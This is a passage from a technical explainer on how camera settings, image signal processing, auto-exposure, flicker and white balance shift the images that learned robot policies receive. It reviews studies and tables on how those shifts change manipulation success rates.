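# How Camera Settings, Firmware and Image Processing Changes Break Learned Robot Policies

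## How a camera turns light into the image a policy receives

A visuomotor policy, or policy, is a neural network that takes camera images, often together with the robot's joint positions, and outputs the robot's next actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, and it also takes a written instruction such as "open the drawer". Both kinds usually learn from recorded demonstrations through behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, a computer stores each camera frame with the action the person chose, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the stored actions. The imaging pipeline is every step between light reaching the camera's sensor and the policy receiving an array of numbers. It processes frames both during the demonstrations and when the robot works on its own. If any step changes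 between the two, the same scene gives the policy different numbers.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *RawVLA* that work on vision-language-action (VLA) models usually starts from finished colour images and treats the camera's processing as fixed and neutral. They tested that assumption in simulation by changing one property of the image processing at a time while keeping the scene, the task and the robot's state the same. Exposure had the largest effect on task success and bit depth the smallest.

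### From light to a RAW image

Light enters through the lens and falls on a grid of photodiodes, which turn photons into electric charge. The exposure time sets how long they collect light. A longer exposure brightens the frame but blurs a moving gripper. The sensor then amplifies the signal by a factor called the analog gain (the ISO setting on a photographer's camera) and converts it to a whole number with 10 to 14 bits, which allows 1,024 to 16,384 levels (Delbracio et al., *Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021). On most webcams and depth cameras, a control loop sets the exposure time and gain unless the user switches it off.

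Image noise comes partly from the random arrival of photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons fluctuates by about 1% from frame to frame, and a pixel that collects 100 fluctuates by about 10%. The readout electronics add a roughly constant error. Gain multiplies the noise along with the signal, so a short exposure at high gain can have the same average brightness as a long exposure at low gain but look noisier up close.

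A photodiode's signal does not distinguish red light from blue, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of colour filters. They usually use the pattern that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975, which has two green filters for each red one and each blue one. The resulting RAW image has one number per pixel, for one colour only. The filters' exact response to each wavelength depends on the sensor model, so RAW red values from different models are not equivalent.

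### The image signal processor

An image signal processor (ISP), which is often a dedicated chip but can be software, turns the RAW image into a colour picture. It first subtracts the black level (the small positive reading a sensor gives in complete darkness), fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. It then demosaics the image by estimating the two missing colours at each pixel from the surrounding pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are interpolated.

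White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate gains so that a grey surface comes out grey under the light in the room. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists three sources for the gains: an automatic algorithm, a manual setting or data stored with the image. A 3 × 3 colour correction matrix then mixes the three channels to convert the sensor's own colour values into a standard colour space.

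Pixel values are linear (twice the light gives twice the pixel value) until the camera applies the tone curve. The curve compresses the sensor's wide range into the narrower range of an ordinary image. It includes gamma encoding, which raises each value to a power below one so that dark tones get more of the available levels. Camera makers also adjust the curve and the colours to make images look better.

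Denoising averages similar pixels to suppress random variation, and sharpening exaggerates the difference between an edge and a blurred copy of it. Denoising algorithms often take the gain and exposure settings as inputs, as Delbracio and colleagues describe, so changing the gain can alter a tabletop's texture in the image as well as its brightness. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) notes that many ISP operations are meant to improve how the picture looks rather than how well a vision model performs. Finally, the ISP rounds each channel to 8 bits, a scale of 0 to 255.

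There is no common standard for this processing. Delbracio and colleagues report that the order of stages varies, with some ISPs denoising before the tone curve, some after it and some at both points. They also report that two manufacturers can tune the same ISP chip to give visibly different pictures.

### From the camera to the network

The camera usually encodes each finished frame as JPEG or video to fit the bandwidth of the cable to the computer. The driver, which is the software on the computer that communicates with the camera, requests a resolution, a frame rate and a pixel format and passes on any settings the user has chosen. A decoder then unpacks the bytes into an array of pixels. Some libraries store colours in the order blue, green, red, and if a program assumes red, green, blue, the policy receives an image in which a red tomato looks blue.

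The policy's own code crops or resizes the frame to a fixed size (224 × 224 pixels for π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence) and normalises the pixel values, often by mapping the range 0 to 255 onto −1 to 1. The constants in that mapping are usually fixed at training time and do not adapt to each frame, so a brightness change still reaches the network.

| Stage | Goes in | Comes out | Fixed, automatic or configurable |
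|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | Light on the sensor | Charge at each pixel | Automatic by default, often configurable |
| Analog gain and digitisation | Charge | RAW image, 10–14 bits | Gain automatic by default, often configurable |
| Black level, defects, shading | RAW image | Corrected RAW image | Factory calibration, with small automatic adjustments |
| Demosaicing | One colour per pixel | Three colours per pixel | Usually fixed in the ISP |
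| White balance | Three channels | Three rescaled channels | Automatic by default, often configurable |
| Colour correction matrix | Sensor colours | Standard colours | Maker's tuning |
| Tone curve | Linear brightness | Encoded brightness | Maker's tuning, sometimes with contrast and gamma controls |
| Denoising and sharpening | Colour image | Smoother image with stronger edges | Maker's tuning, often varying with gain, sometimes configurable |
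| 8-bit rounding | Fine-grained values | Whole numbers, 0–255 | Fixed by the output format |
| Encoding | 8-bit image | Compressed bytes | Configurable within the formats on offer |
| Driver and decoding | Bytes | Pixel array | Depends on software version and format settings |
| Cropping and resizing | Pixel array | Array of the policy's input size | Configurable in the policy's code |
| Normalisation | 0–255 | Small numbers around zero | Fixed at training time |

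Image processing can also run on the computer instead of in the camera. For their real-robot tests, Liu and colleagues used three industrial cameras that stream 12-bit RAW readings at 30 frames a second. Their own software subtracted the black level, demosaiced each frame and shrank it to 228 × 171 pixels. All three cameras were the same model, but their lenses and apertures differed, and so did the brightness of their RAW streams. The team had to raise the gain on one camera to match the others before collecting demonstrations.

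### The chain as one function

Each stage takes an array and returns another, so the pipeline is a composition of functions. Let *L* be the light that falls on the sensor. In a typical camera the image *x* that the policy receives is

*x* = (*n* ∘ *r* ∘ *k* ∘ *q* ∘ *s* ∘ *t* ∘ *c* ∘ *w* ∘ *m* ∘ *e*)(*L*),

which reads from right to left: *e* is exposure, gain and conversion to RAW, with the small corrections that follow; *m* is demosaicing; *w* white balance; *c* the colour correction matrix; *t* the tone curve; *s* denoising and sharpening; *q* rounding to 8 bits; *k* encoding, transport and decoding; *r* cropping and resizing; *n* normalisation. The policy π then computes the action *a* = π(*x*), leaving aside its other inputs.

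Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, use a compact version of this, writing all the processing after the RAW image *R* as a single function Φ, so that *x* = Φ(*R*). Training fits π to images of the form Φ(*R*). If an update or a changed setting replaces Φ with a different function Φ′, the policy receives Φ′(*R*), even though the scene and the network's weights haven't changed. A robot can also be affected by changes in the lens, the sensor and the gain, which act before Φ, inside *e*, and which their framework leaves out.

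### One grey pixel

Take a grey patch on a table and suppose that, with no amplification, its light adds 0.009 of the sensor's full range every millisecond. An exposure of 10 milliseconds brings the pixel to 0.09. An analog gain of 2 brings it to 0.18. Since the patch is grey, a correct white balance and colour matrix leave its three channels equal, and to keep the sum short assume that they leave the level alone as well. Gamma encoding with an exponent of 1/2.2 gives

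0.18^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.459, and 0.459 × 255 ≈ 117.

Doubling the exposure time to 20 milliseconds raises the linear value to 0.36 and the encoded value to 160. Twice the light increases the encoded value by a factor of 1.37, which is 2^(1/2.2). After normalisation to the range −1 to 1, the policy's input at that pixel rises from −0.08 to 0.25. Doubling the gain instead gives the same encoded value on average, with less motion blur and more noise than the longer exposure.

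Real cameras seldom use a pure power law. The sRGB curve, the most common standard, has a short straight section near black and uses an exponent of 1/2.4 above it. It maps the original patch to 118. It differs more from a pure power law in the deepest shadows, and a manufacturer's own tone curve can differ much more.

### What later processing can undo

The doubled exposure is easy to reverse. Dividing 160 by 1.37 returns 117, up to rounding. Software can also reverse a known white-balance gain, an invertible colour matrix or a known tone curve. It needs the amounts to do this, so in practice someone must have recorded the exposure time and gain with each frame.

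Clipping is different because it removes detail that no later stage can restore. A sheet of white paper at 0.9 of full range and a pale grey card next to it at 0.6 are encoded as 243 and 202, which makes the edge between them easy to find. Doubling the exposure should raise their linear values to 1.8 and 1.2, but the sensor stops at 1, so both are encoded as 255. Halving the linear values afterwards turns both into 186, and the edge is still missing.

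Dark frames lose information to rounding. With one sixty-fourth of the usual light, a 10-bit sensor records every surface that would normally fall between about 0.16 and 0.22 of full range as level 3 out of 1,023. Multiplying by 64 restores their brightness but not the differences between them. Motion blur, heavy denoising, shrinking and lossy compression also discard detail permanently.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of this matters to a policy. They used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, and shifted the exposure by a number of stops (one stop doubles or halves the light). They then passed on the shifted image as it was, corrected the brightness on the finished colour image, or corrected it on the RAW image. For π0.5, a successor to π0 that succeeded in 97.1% of rollouts (single attempts at a task) with normal images, the success rates were:

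| Exposure shift | No correction | Corrected on the finished image | Corrected on the RAW image |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 stops | 0.0% | 16.9% | 95.8% |
| −6 stops | 32.3% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| +1 stop | 96.4% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| +3 stops | 34.5% | 39.7% | 92.1% |
| +4 stops | 4.7% | 6.8% | 20.4% |

A one-stop shift hardly affected this policy. At +4 stops even the RAW correction failed, because every RAW value above one sixteenth of full range had already clipped. The gap between the last two columns at +3 stops is probably due partly to a second round of clipping, because the simulated ISP multiplies red by 1.8 and blue by 1.7 and clips whatever exceeds the range.

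The good results for very dark frames depend on the simulated sensor having no noise. In a separate experiment, the team darkened the RAW image, added realistic shot and readout noise, and then restored the brightness. At −6 stops, π0.5 succeeded in 0.1% of 2,000 rollouts, against 96.7% for the same correction without noise. The noise has such a large effect because a pixel normally at 0.18 keeps a signal of only 0.0028 after that darkening, which is less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.0033.

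These images are simulated, and the team reconstructed their RAW values from rendered colour pictures, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a physical camera. One of the six policies, Qwen3-OFT, scored 17% after a corrected shift of one stop up and 97% after a corrected shift of six stops down. Loss of image information cannot explain that order, so its results deserve little weight here. The broad pattern, that information lost early stays lost, still follows from the arithmetic. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about physical cameras, where the original signal at the sensor limits what any later processing can achieve.

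### Distribution shift in a closed loop

A reversible change can still break a policy if nobody reverses it. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Oala and colleagues name a change of camera type or settings as a common cause of distribution shift in images.

Baek and colleagues showed the effect with a real camera. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and photographed each one with the room lights on and off and with many combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, for 202,000 images in all. Although the picture on the screen stayed the same between settings, some captures lost the features that a classifier needs. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs gave the captures scores that ranged from familiar to unfamiliar, with no clear boundary. Classifiers did best on captures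 that resembled their training data, which were not always the ones that people would find attractive. A better-looking picture from a new camera may therefore be a worse input for a robot.

Many robustness tests alter images after the camera has processed them, for example by adding random noise. This is easy, but it can produce images that no camera would. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces noise through an image-processing pipeline. Demosaicing spreads the noise between neighbouring pixels, gamma encoding amplifies it and JPEG compression reduces it. Oala and colleagues therefore count a test image as physically faithful only if some version of the processing could have produced it from a RAW image.

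A robot works in a closed loop, where each action moves the arm and changes the next image, which determines the next action. An image classifier has no such loop, so mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to views that no demonstration contains, where the policy's next action is even less reliable. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces the idea of compounding error to work by Pomerleau in 1988.

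A policy that makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a 100-step task spends one step in error on average if each mistake affects only that step. If the first mistake leaves the robot lost for the rest of the task, the average is 37 steps. At a 5% error rate, the two averages are 5 and 81. The second case is pessimistic, since real policies often recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes it as an inability to get back on track, and total error then grows with the square of the task's length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the growth can be exponential for continuous actions such as joint movements, even in physically stable systems. It also finds that demonstrations with good coverage of the possible situations avoid the problem.

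Camera changes undercut that recovery. After an ordinary slip, the policy can steer the arm back to a position that the demonstrations cover, where the images are familiar again. After a change in exposure or colour processing, every position gives an unfamiliar image, including the right one, for as long as the change lasts. Extra demonstrations of recovery help less than usual if they were recorded with the old settings.

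The damage from a camera change is hard to measure offline because a policy's errors can build up over a trajectory. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error a policy makes on the expert's recorded states from the error it accumulates over a whole trajectory, which can be far larger. If an engineer swaps a camera and checks how much the predicted actions change on a few test frames, a small change does not rule out a large accumulated error. The accumulated error matters more, and rollouts are needed to measure it.

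Many current policies predict several actions from each image, so they respond to new images less often. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains the usual reasoning, which is that fewer decisions per task leave fewer chances for errors to compound. But each image then determines more of the arm's motion, so one badly exposed frame can cause several wrong movements in a row.

A policy's actions can change the camera's settings as well as the scene. When a white gripper moves close to the lens, it fills the frame with bright pixels, the automatic exposure control cuts the exposure, and the table behind the gripper looks darker in the following frames.

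## Auto-exposure

Auto-exposure is a control loop that adjusts a camera's exposure time and gain to keep image brightness near a target. When a cloud dims the room, the camera collects light for longer or amplifies the signal more, so the policy receives an image of roughly the usual brightness. Because the loop reacts to everything in the frame, it also changes the image when the light is constant but a dark or bright object, such as the robot's own arm, moves into view.

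### The control loop

Webcam makers seldom publish how auto-exposure works in their products. Raspberry Pi's *Camera Algorithm and Tuning Guide* describes the algorithm used on the company's single-board computers in detail, and libcamera, open-source camera software for Linux, documents a similar one. The software measures a frame's brightness, compares it with a target, calculates how much more or less exposure the next frames need, and divides that amount between exposure time and gain.

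Photographers call the measurement metering. On the Raspberry Pi 5, the ISP divides the frame into 16 × 16 regions, and the software computes a weighted average

*Y* = Σ *wᵢYᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *Yᵢ* is the brightness of region *i* and *wᵢ* is its weight, a whole number from 0 to 15. Equal weights give a plain average. Larger weights in the middle give centre-weighted metering, and zero weight everywhere except a small central patch gives spot metering. The Linux kernel's *Camera Control Reference* lists all of these, along with a "matrix" option whose method depends on the device. Two cameras in automatic mode can therefore respond differently to the same scene.

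The target average brightness in Raspberry Pi's example settings is 0.16 of full range in the dark and rises slowly to 0.17 at 10,000 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface). It applies to linear brightness, before the tone curve, as does the target that FLIR's *Auto Algorithm Control* describes for its industrial cameras. After gamma encoding with an exponent of 1/2.2, a linear value of 0.16 becomes 111 on the 0 to 255 scale. If the measured average is 0.08, the camera needs twice the total exposure, which is the exposure time multiplied by the gain. If some pixels clip as the exposure increases, doubling it less than doubles the average, so libcamera finds the factor by repeatedly comparing the average with the target.

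Using only average brightness to set exposure works badly for some scenes. A sheet of white paper that fills the frame would come out dull grey, because the loop would darken it to 0.16. Raspberry Pi therefore adds limits based on the histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. One rule requires the brightest 2% of pixels to average at least a minimum value, and an optional rule keeps that average below a maximum to prevent clipping. The minimum is 0.4 in the guide's example settings and 0.2 in part of libcamera's settings file for the IMX708, a common small sensor. For a frame filled with white paper, those two minimums give images one stop apart.

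### Settling time

The loop corrects exposure gradually, at a speed that defaults to 0.2 on the Raspberry Pi, where 1 means an immediate change. In a rough model where each frame closes 20% of the remaining gap, 0.8ⁿ of the gap is left after *n* frames, so the loop needs 11 frames, or 0.37 seconds at 30 frames a second, to close 90% of it. At the IMX708 file's speed of 0.15, it needs 15 frames, or half a second. Real cameras also take a few frames to apply a new setting, and the Raspberry Pi can cut exposure faster than in this model when a scene suddenly becomes too bright.

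The filter smooths exposure changes for human viewers. According to a comment in libcamera (2024), the algorithm runs at full speed for the first ten frames, then slows down to avoid jarring changes between frames. Raspberry Pi's software recommends that applications discard six frames at start-up while the exposure settles. A robot program that starts the policy as soon as it opens the camera may feed it frames that are much darker or brighter than the rest of the rollout.

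### Exposure time or gain

Many pairs of exposure time and gain give the same average brightness, so the camera needs a rule for choosing one. Raspberry Pi uses two lists. In the example settings, the exposure times are 0.1, 15, 30, 60 and 120 milliseconds and the gains are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The software lengthens the exposure to the first time on its list, raises the gain to the first gain, lengthens the exposure to the second time, and so on until it reaches the total it needs. For a scene that needs 10 milliseconds at a gain of 1 in normal light, the rule gives:

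| Light on the scene | Total exposure needed (ms × gain) | Exposure time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 10 ms | 1.0 |
| One half | 20 | 15 ms | 1.3 |
| One quarter | 40 | 20 ms | 2.0 |
| One eighth | 80 | 30 ms | 2.7 |
| One sixteenth | 160 | 53 ms | 3.0 |

All five images have the same average brightness, but they differ in blur and noise. A gripper moving at 0.3 metres a second travels 3 millimetres during the 10-millisecond exposure and 16 millimetres during the 53-millisecond one. If 640 pixels span a 640-millimetre bench, the smear grows from 3 pixels to 16. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the whole background smears, and the smear may be worst when the policy is lining up a grasp.

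At constant image brightness, the ratio of photon noise to signal grows with the square root of the gain. This ratio is 1.7 times as large in the last row of the table as in the first.

Other cameras divide the exposure differently. libcamera's code for Intel's IPU3 image processor lengthens the exposure to its limit before raising the gain. With a limit of 33 milliseconds, quarter light would give a 33-millisecond exposure at a gain of 1.2, while the lists above give 20 milliseconds at a gain of 2. The 20-millisecond image has less blur and more noise at the same average brightness, so a check of brightness alone would miss the difference.

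### Mains flicker

Many lamps on mains power brighten and dim twice in each cycle of the supply, which is 100 times a second at 50 Hz and 120 times at 60 Hz. An exposure that lasts a whole number of these pulses, meaning a multiple of 10 milliseconds at 50 Hz or 8.3 milliseconds at 60 Hz, collects the same amount of light whenever it starts. With any other exposure time the amount varies, and because most small sensors read the image row by row, the variation appears as light and dark bands across the frame.

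Cameras offer a flicker setting that restricts the exposure to these steps. Raspberry Pi's software can do this if the application supplies the length of the lighting cycle. With this restriction, a small change in light can double the exposure time. Under 50 Hz lamps, a scene that needs a total exposure of 19 gets 10 milliseconds at a gain of 1.9. If the light falls by 5%, the total becomes 20 and the camera can switch to 20 milliseconds at a gain of 1. Average brightness stays the same, but motion blur doubles. If the light is so bright that the scene needs less than 10 milliseconds, no step fits, and the image will either show some flicker or be overexposed.

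The setting can also be wrong for the building's mains frequency. A 60 Hz filter allows an exposure of 8.3 milliseconds. If the light from a lamp on 50 Hz power varies smoothly by 30% either side of its average, that exposure leaves the image's brightness varying by about 6% either way. At 30 frames a second, the pattern repeats every three frames. The front camera in an experiment by Simon Cowling, described below, had this mismatch. Cowling advises against correcting the setting after recording the demonstrations, because the correction would also change the images.

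### Frame rate

At 30 frames a second, an exposure can last at most 33 milliseconds. In a dim room, the camera can raise the gain or lower its frame rate to allow longer exposures. Microsoft's documentation for the Windows camera control *KSPROPERTY_CAMERACONTROL_AUTO_EXPOSURE_PRIORITY* gives the example of a drop to 25 frames a second, which allows 40 milliseconds. At 15 frames a second, the limit is 67 milliseconds, one stop more than at 30.

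The feature is off by default, according to the Linux kernel's documentation. It can cut the frame rate by much more than half. A commenter in *Drop is video frame rate in kernel .34* (2010), a Linux bug report, wrote that dim indoor light can require an exposure of 200 milliseconds, which limits video to 5 frames a second. In *Webcam capture low framerates in low light*, a laptop owner describes getting 10 frames a second from a 60-frame webcam in a moderately lit room and the full 60 in sunshine. These are individual reports, but they are consistent with the limit that exposure time puts on frame rate.

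A lower frame rate gives a robot's policy older information. If a control program requests 30 images a second and the camera delivers 15, every other request returns a frame that the policy has already processed, even though the arm has since moved. A policy that takes two consecutive frames as input may then receive two identical ones, which would normally mean that nothing in the scene is moving. Demonstrations recorded in good light don't contain identical frames while the arm is moving.

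### Sudden changes in light

Auto-exposure sets the next exposure from frames already captured, so it always lags behind changes in lighting. The clearest measurements of this delay come from visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot works out its position by matching features between successive camera images.

Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues (2026), in *Bracketing Shows the Way*, drove a remote-controlled car with two cameras out of a tunnel, from about 30 lux into 80,000 lux, a difference of more than 11 stops. With ordinary auto-exposure, the images became almost entirely overexposed, and the number of reliable feature matches fell to nearly zero for about a second. Two standard SLAM systems made errors of 9.8 and 11.0 metres over 5-metre stretches of the route, about 70 and 23 times their errors in ordinary conditions. The team's own system had an error of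 5.0 metres with auto-exposure and 1.1 metres when the cameras cycled continuously through dark, medium and bright exposures, so the problem lay largely in the images. Driving into the tunnel caused no similar problem, because the light fell more gradually.

The one-second figure covers only about four frames, because the team reduced the cameras to 4 frames a second to imitate a car moving at 32 metres a second. A camera at 30 frames a second would capture four frames in 0.13 seconds. When the team varied the frame rate, auto-exposure and the cycling method performed similarly at lower simulated speeds, but auto-exposure's error rose sharply at higher speeds, where the loop had fewer frames in which to adjust.

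Auto-exposure worked well in ordinary light. All the SLAM systems in the comparison had similar, low errors with it indoors and in a forest. Gamache and colleagues cite the same conclusion from *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (2025), an earlier benchmark of eight exposure-control methods by several of the same researchers.

A robot arm on a bench seldom faces an 11-stop change in brightness, but a wrist camera that swings past a window or lamp can face a smaller one within a few frames. The SLAM results apply only partly to arms. They show how long a camera can take to recover and that saturated frames lose scene features. However, SLAM software compares each image with other recent ones, whereas a policy depends on how closely the image resembles its training data, so a moderate brightness error that SLAM tolerates might still disturb a policy.

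### When the robot changes the exposure

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. A bench has a linear brightness of 0.20 and fills the frame. The loop uses a plain average, has no histogram limits and has settled with 0.20 as its target. A black gripper with a brightness of 0.03 then moves in and covers 30% of the image. The new mean is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.149,

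so the loop raises the signal by a factor of 0.20 / 0.149 ≈ 1.34. The bench goes from 0.20 to 0.268, and its encoded value from about 123 to 140, though the light on it is unchanged. After normalisation to the range −1 to 1, its pixels move from −0.04 to 0.10. The gripper also brightens, from 52 to 59.

The size of the shift depends on the gripper's colour, how much of the frame it covers and how the camera meters:

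| What moves in | Metering | Change in exposure | Encoded value of the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black gripper, 10% of the frame | Plain average | × 1.09 | 128 |
| Black gripper, 30% | Plain average | × 1.34 | 140 |
| Black gripper, 50% | Plain average | × 1.74 | 158 |
| Black gripper, 30%, in the middle | Middle counts three times as much | × 1.92 | 165 |
| White gripper (0.80), 30% | Plain average | × 0.53 | 92 |

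Histogram limits can change these results. Suppose the brightest 2% of pixels must average at least 0.4, as in Raspberry Pi's example settings, and the general target is 0.16. With only the bare bench in view, the loop sets the bench to 0.4. When the black gripper arrives, the bench is still the brightest thing in view, so the exposure does not change. If a white gripper four times as bright as the bench arrives instead, the loop sets the gripper to 0.4, which leaves the bench at 0.1 and lowers its encoded value from 168 to 90. A real bench usually has some pale object or reflection on it that would reduce these swings.

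If the operator recorded the demonstrations with auto-exposure on, the training images contain the same brightening whenever the gripper approaches, and the policy may learn to work with it. The images shift away from the training distribution, and the policy can fail, when the relationship between the arm's position and the exposure changes. This can happen if someone replaces a black gripper with a white one, a person in a dark jacket stands in view, or a bright box appears on the bench. It can also happen if the arm moves faster than it did in the demonstrations, because the auto-exposure loop then has less time to settle before the gripper closes.

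It is unclear whether a shift of this size matters. An exposure factor of 1.34 is less than half a stop, but Liu and colleagues count exposure among the imaging properties that influence a VLA's actions. A policy trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations may be more sensitive to it than a large pretrained model.

### Cowling's test in low light

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured how a much darker room affected four policies when the cameras stayed in automatic mode. The robot was an SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints, with a fixed Logitech webcam in front and a generic USB camera on the wrist, both at 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames a second. The task was to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones and put the green ball in a basket within 30 seconds.

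Cowling trained all four policies on the same 50 demonstrations, recorded at about 500 lux. ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller networks that learned the task without a pretrained robot model. SmolVLA and π0.5 are VLAs that Cowling fine-tuned from their published versions. Each policy attempted the task from the same ten ball positions on two consecutive days in November 2026. On the first day, the room's lamps were on and the workspace averaged 519 lux. On the second, Cowling switched off the lamps and screened the windows, which reduced the average to 45 lux, 3.5 stops less.

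| Policy | Successes at about 520 lux | Successes at about 45 lux |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/10 | 1/10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| π0.5 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| All four | 20/40 | 19/40 |

The overall change was −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −23 to +19). Cowling estimates a 19% probability that the true average drop was at least 10 points and a 2.4% probability that it was at least 20.

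The recorded video shows why so little happened. The light reaching the two camera positions had fallen by factors of 10.7 and 10.2, but mean luma (the brightness of an encoded pixel, from 0 to 255) fell by only 3% for the front camera, from 161 to 156, and 19% for the wrist camera, from 162 to 130. After undoing the gamma encoding, Cowling calculates that the images contained 7% and 38% less linear light. Both cameras were in automatic exposure mode when Cowling checked them, and auto-exposure most likely compensated for the rest of the drop. The wrist camera probably came closer to the limits of its exposure range, though the experiment did not log exposure times or gains.

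Cowling also checked whether longer exposure had lowered the frame rate or added motion blur. Both cameras had dynamic frame rate switched on, although their drivers leave it off by default. If the frame rate had halved, about 50% of frames would have been repeats while the scene was moving. The share rose only from 10% to 13% on the front camera and from 7.5% to 9.4% on the wrist camera. After correcting for brightness, Cowling found no change in the wrist camera's sharpness, and so no sign of extra motion blur. The effect on noise is unknown because the policies received uncompressed frames, but Cowling measured compressed recordings, and video compression removes most grain. If the cameras compensated mainly through gain, the experiment could not show how much that degraded the images.

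In low light, rollouts with brighter front images succeeded more often (correlation 0.40). Cowling attributes this to what happened in each rollout rather than to exposure, because an episode's average brightness also depends on where the arm was, how the ball moved and how long the attempt lasted.

The experiment has clear limits:

- It covers one rig, one task and one trained version of each policy, with ten rollouts per policy and lighting condition. With ten rollouts in each condition, a true fall from 70% to 40% would reach statistical significance only about 12% of the time.
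- Cowling did not run a comparison with locked exposure. The role of auto-exposure is an inference from the images and the settings, and Cowling read the settings only after the rollouts.
- The two conditions ran on different days, and low light changed the colour and direction of the light as well as its level.
- One person, who knew the condition, placed the ball and scored every attempt. SmolVLA's two successes in normal light left almost no room for it to get worse.

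Cowling accidentally ran the low-light Diffusion Policy block twice, ten minutes apart, which gave a useful measure of the randomness. The policy succeeded seven times in each run, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as often as chance would predict.

The cameras produced almost no dark images, so the results don't show that these policies can cope with them. Cowling argues more broadly that a real camera adjusts for room light before the policy receives the image, which may explain a disagreement in earlier research. Cowling notes that one simulated benchmark ranks lighting among the most damaging changes for manipulation policies, while an experiment on a real robot found it among the easier ones. Simulators usually alter the finished image directly, whereas a real robot's exposure loop can cancel much of the change first. This explanation is plausible,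 but the studies also differ in their tasks, policies and severity of lighting changes, and nobody has yet repeated one of them with the exposure loop as the only difference.

### Evidence that auto-exposure harms a policy

The opposite risk, that auto-exposure introduces changes that the training data never contained, has much weaker experimental support. *LEGS* (2026) comes closest to measuring this directly on a robot. It trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid entirely on synthetic images, colour-matched to a RealSense D435 camera with fixed settings (a 10-millisecond exposure and a white balance of 3000 K). The policies had to walk to an orange, pick it up, carry it to a low table and put it down. *LEGS* then tested the same policies with the camera's exposure and white balance on automatic.

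| Training set | Fixed camera settings | Automatic exposure and white balance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 synthetic demonstrations | 23/60 | 18/60 |
| 50 synthetic demonstrations | 17/60 | 14/60 |

Each total combines three pretrained models with 20 attempts each. The fixed settings did better than the automatic ones in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. The differences are small, however, and *LEGS* reports *p* = 0.41 for the larger training set, so chance could easily explain the difference there. Exposure and white balance changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. The synthetic training images also imitated the fixed settings, so the test measures the effect of training on one kind of image and running on another. It provides little evidence about policies trained and run with auto-exposure on, which is the usual arrangement on a bench.

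The auto-exposure loop itself can fail. In *D455 Auto-Exposure Gradually Overexposes (White-Out) After Startup on ROS1 Noetic*, a user of Intel's RealSense D455 depth camera reports that, with auto-exposure on, colour images start out normal and turn completely white within seconds. Restarting the software fixed the problem only temporarily, and the thread contains no diagnosis. Once the images are white, a policy has no usable input from that camera, however it was trained.

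No published robot experiment appears to test the case in the gripper example, where the arm's own movement changes the exposure and the policy then fails because of it. The optical mechanism is certain because it follows from how the loop works, but its effect on success rates is unmeasured. This could easily be tested by running the policy with a black cover and then a white one on the same gripper, using both auto-exposure and locked exposure with each cover. The drop in success from black to white under locked exposure would show how much harm comes from the gripper's unfamiliar colour, and any further drop under auto-exposure would show how much comes from the loop.

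## White balance and colour rendering

White paper under a halogen lamp reflects more red light than blue, but it looks white to a person because human vision adapts to the light. Cameras imitate this with white balance. Automatic white balance estimates the light's colour from the frame, so a new object can change the colour of everything else in it even when the light stays the same, just as it can change the brightness under auto-exposure.

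### Three gains and a matrix

White balance works on linear pixel values, before the tone curve. If a grey surface gives sensor readings *R*, *G* and *B* under the light in the room, the gains are

red gain = *G* / *R*, green gain = 1, blue gain = *G* / *B*,

and multiplying by them makes the three readings equal. The gains also compensate for the sensor, whose filters do not respond equally strongly to the three colours. In MathWorks' *end to end implementation of digital camera processing pipeline*, a camera file holds the multipliers 495, 256, 256 and 324 for the red, two green and blue filters of the mosaic. Dividing by the green value gives a red gain of 1.93 and a blue gain of 1.27.

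White balance applies the same gains to every pixel. As Afifi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography*, this usually assumes that one light source illuminates the whole scene. If a bench has a window on one side and a warm lamp on the other, gains that neutralise one side leave a tint on the other.

White balance gains make greys neutral, but other colours stay slightly wrong because the sensor's filters overlap. The 3 × 3 colour correction matrix corrects them by computing each output channel as a weighted sum of all three balanced channels. STMicroelectronics' *How to tune ISP using the STM32 ISP IQTune* tells developers to tune both the gains and the matrix for each type of light. Smartphones typically blend two preset matrices according to the estimated colour of the light, so a wrong estimate can change the matrix as well as the gains.

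To match its synthetic images to the robot's camera, the *LEGS* team fitted such a matrix. It photographed a chart of 24 coloured patches with the phone that had scanned the room and with the robot's own camera, then converted the patch colours to linear values. With the phone's values in a 24 × 3 array *Q* and the robot camera's in an array *P*, the matrix that best maps one to the other is

*M* = (*Q*ᵀ*Q*)⁻¹*Q*ᵀ*P*.

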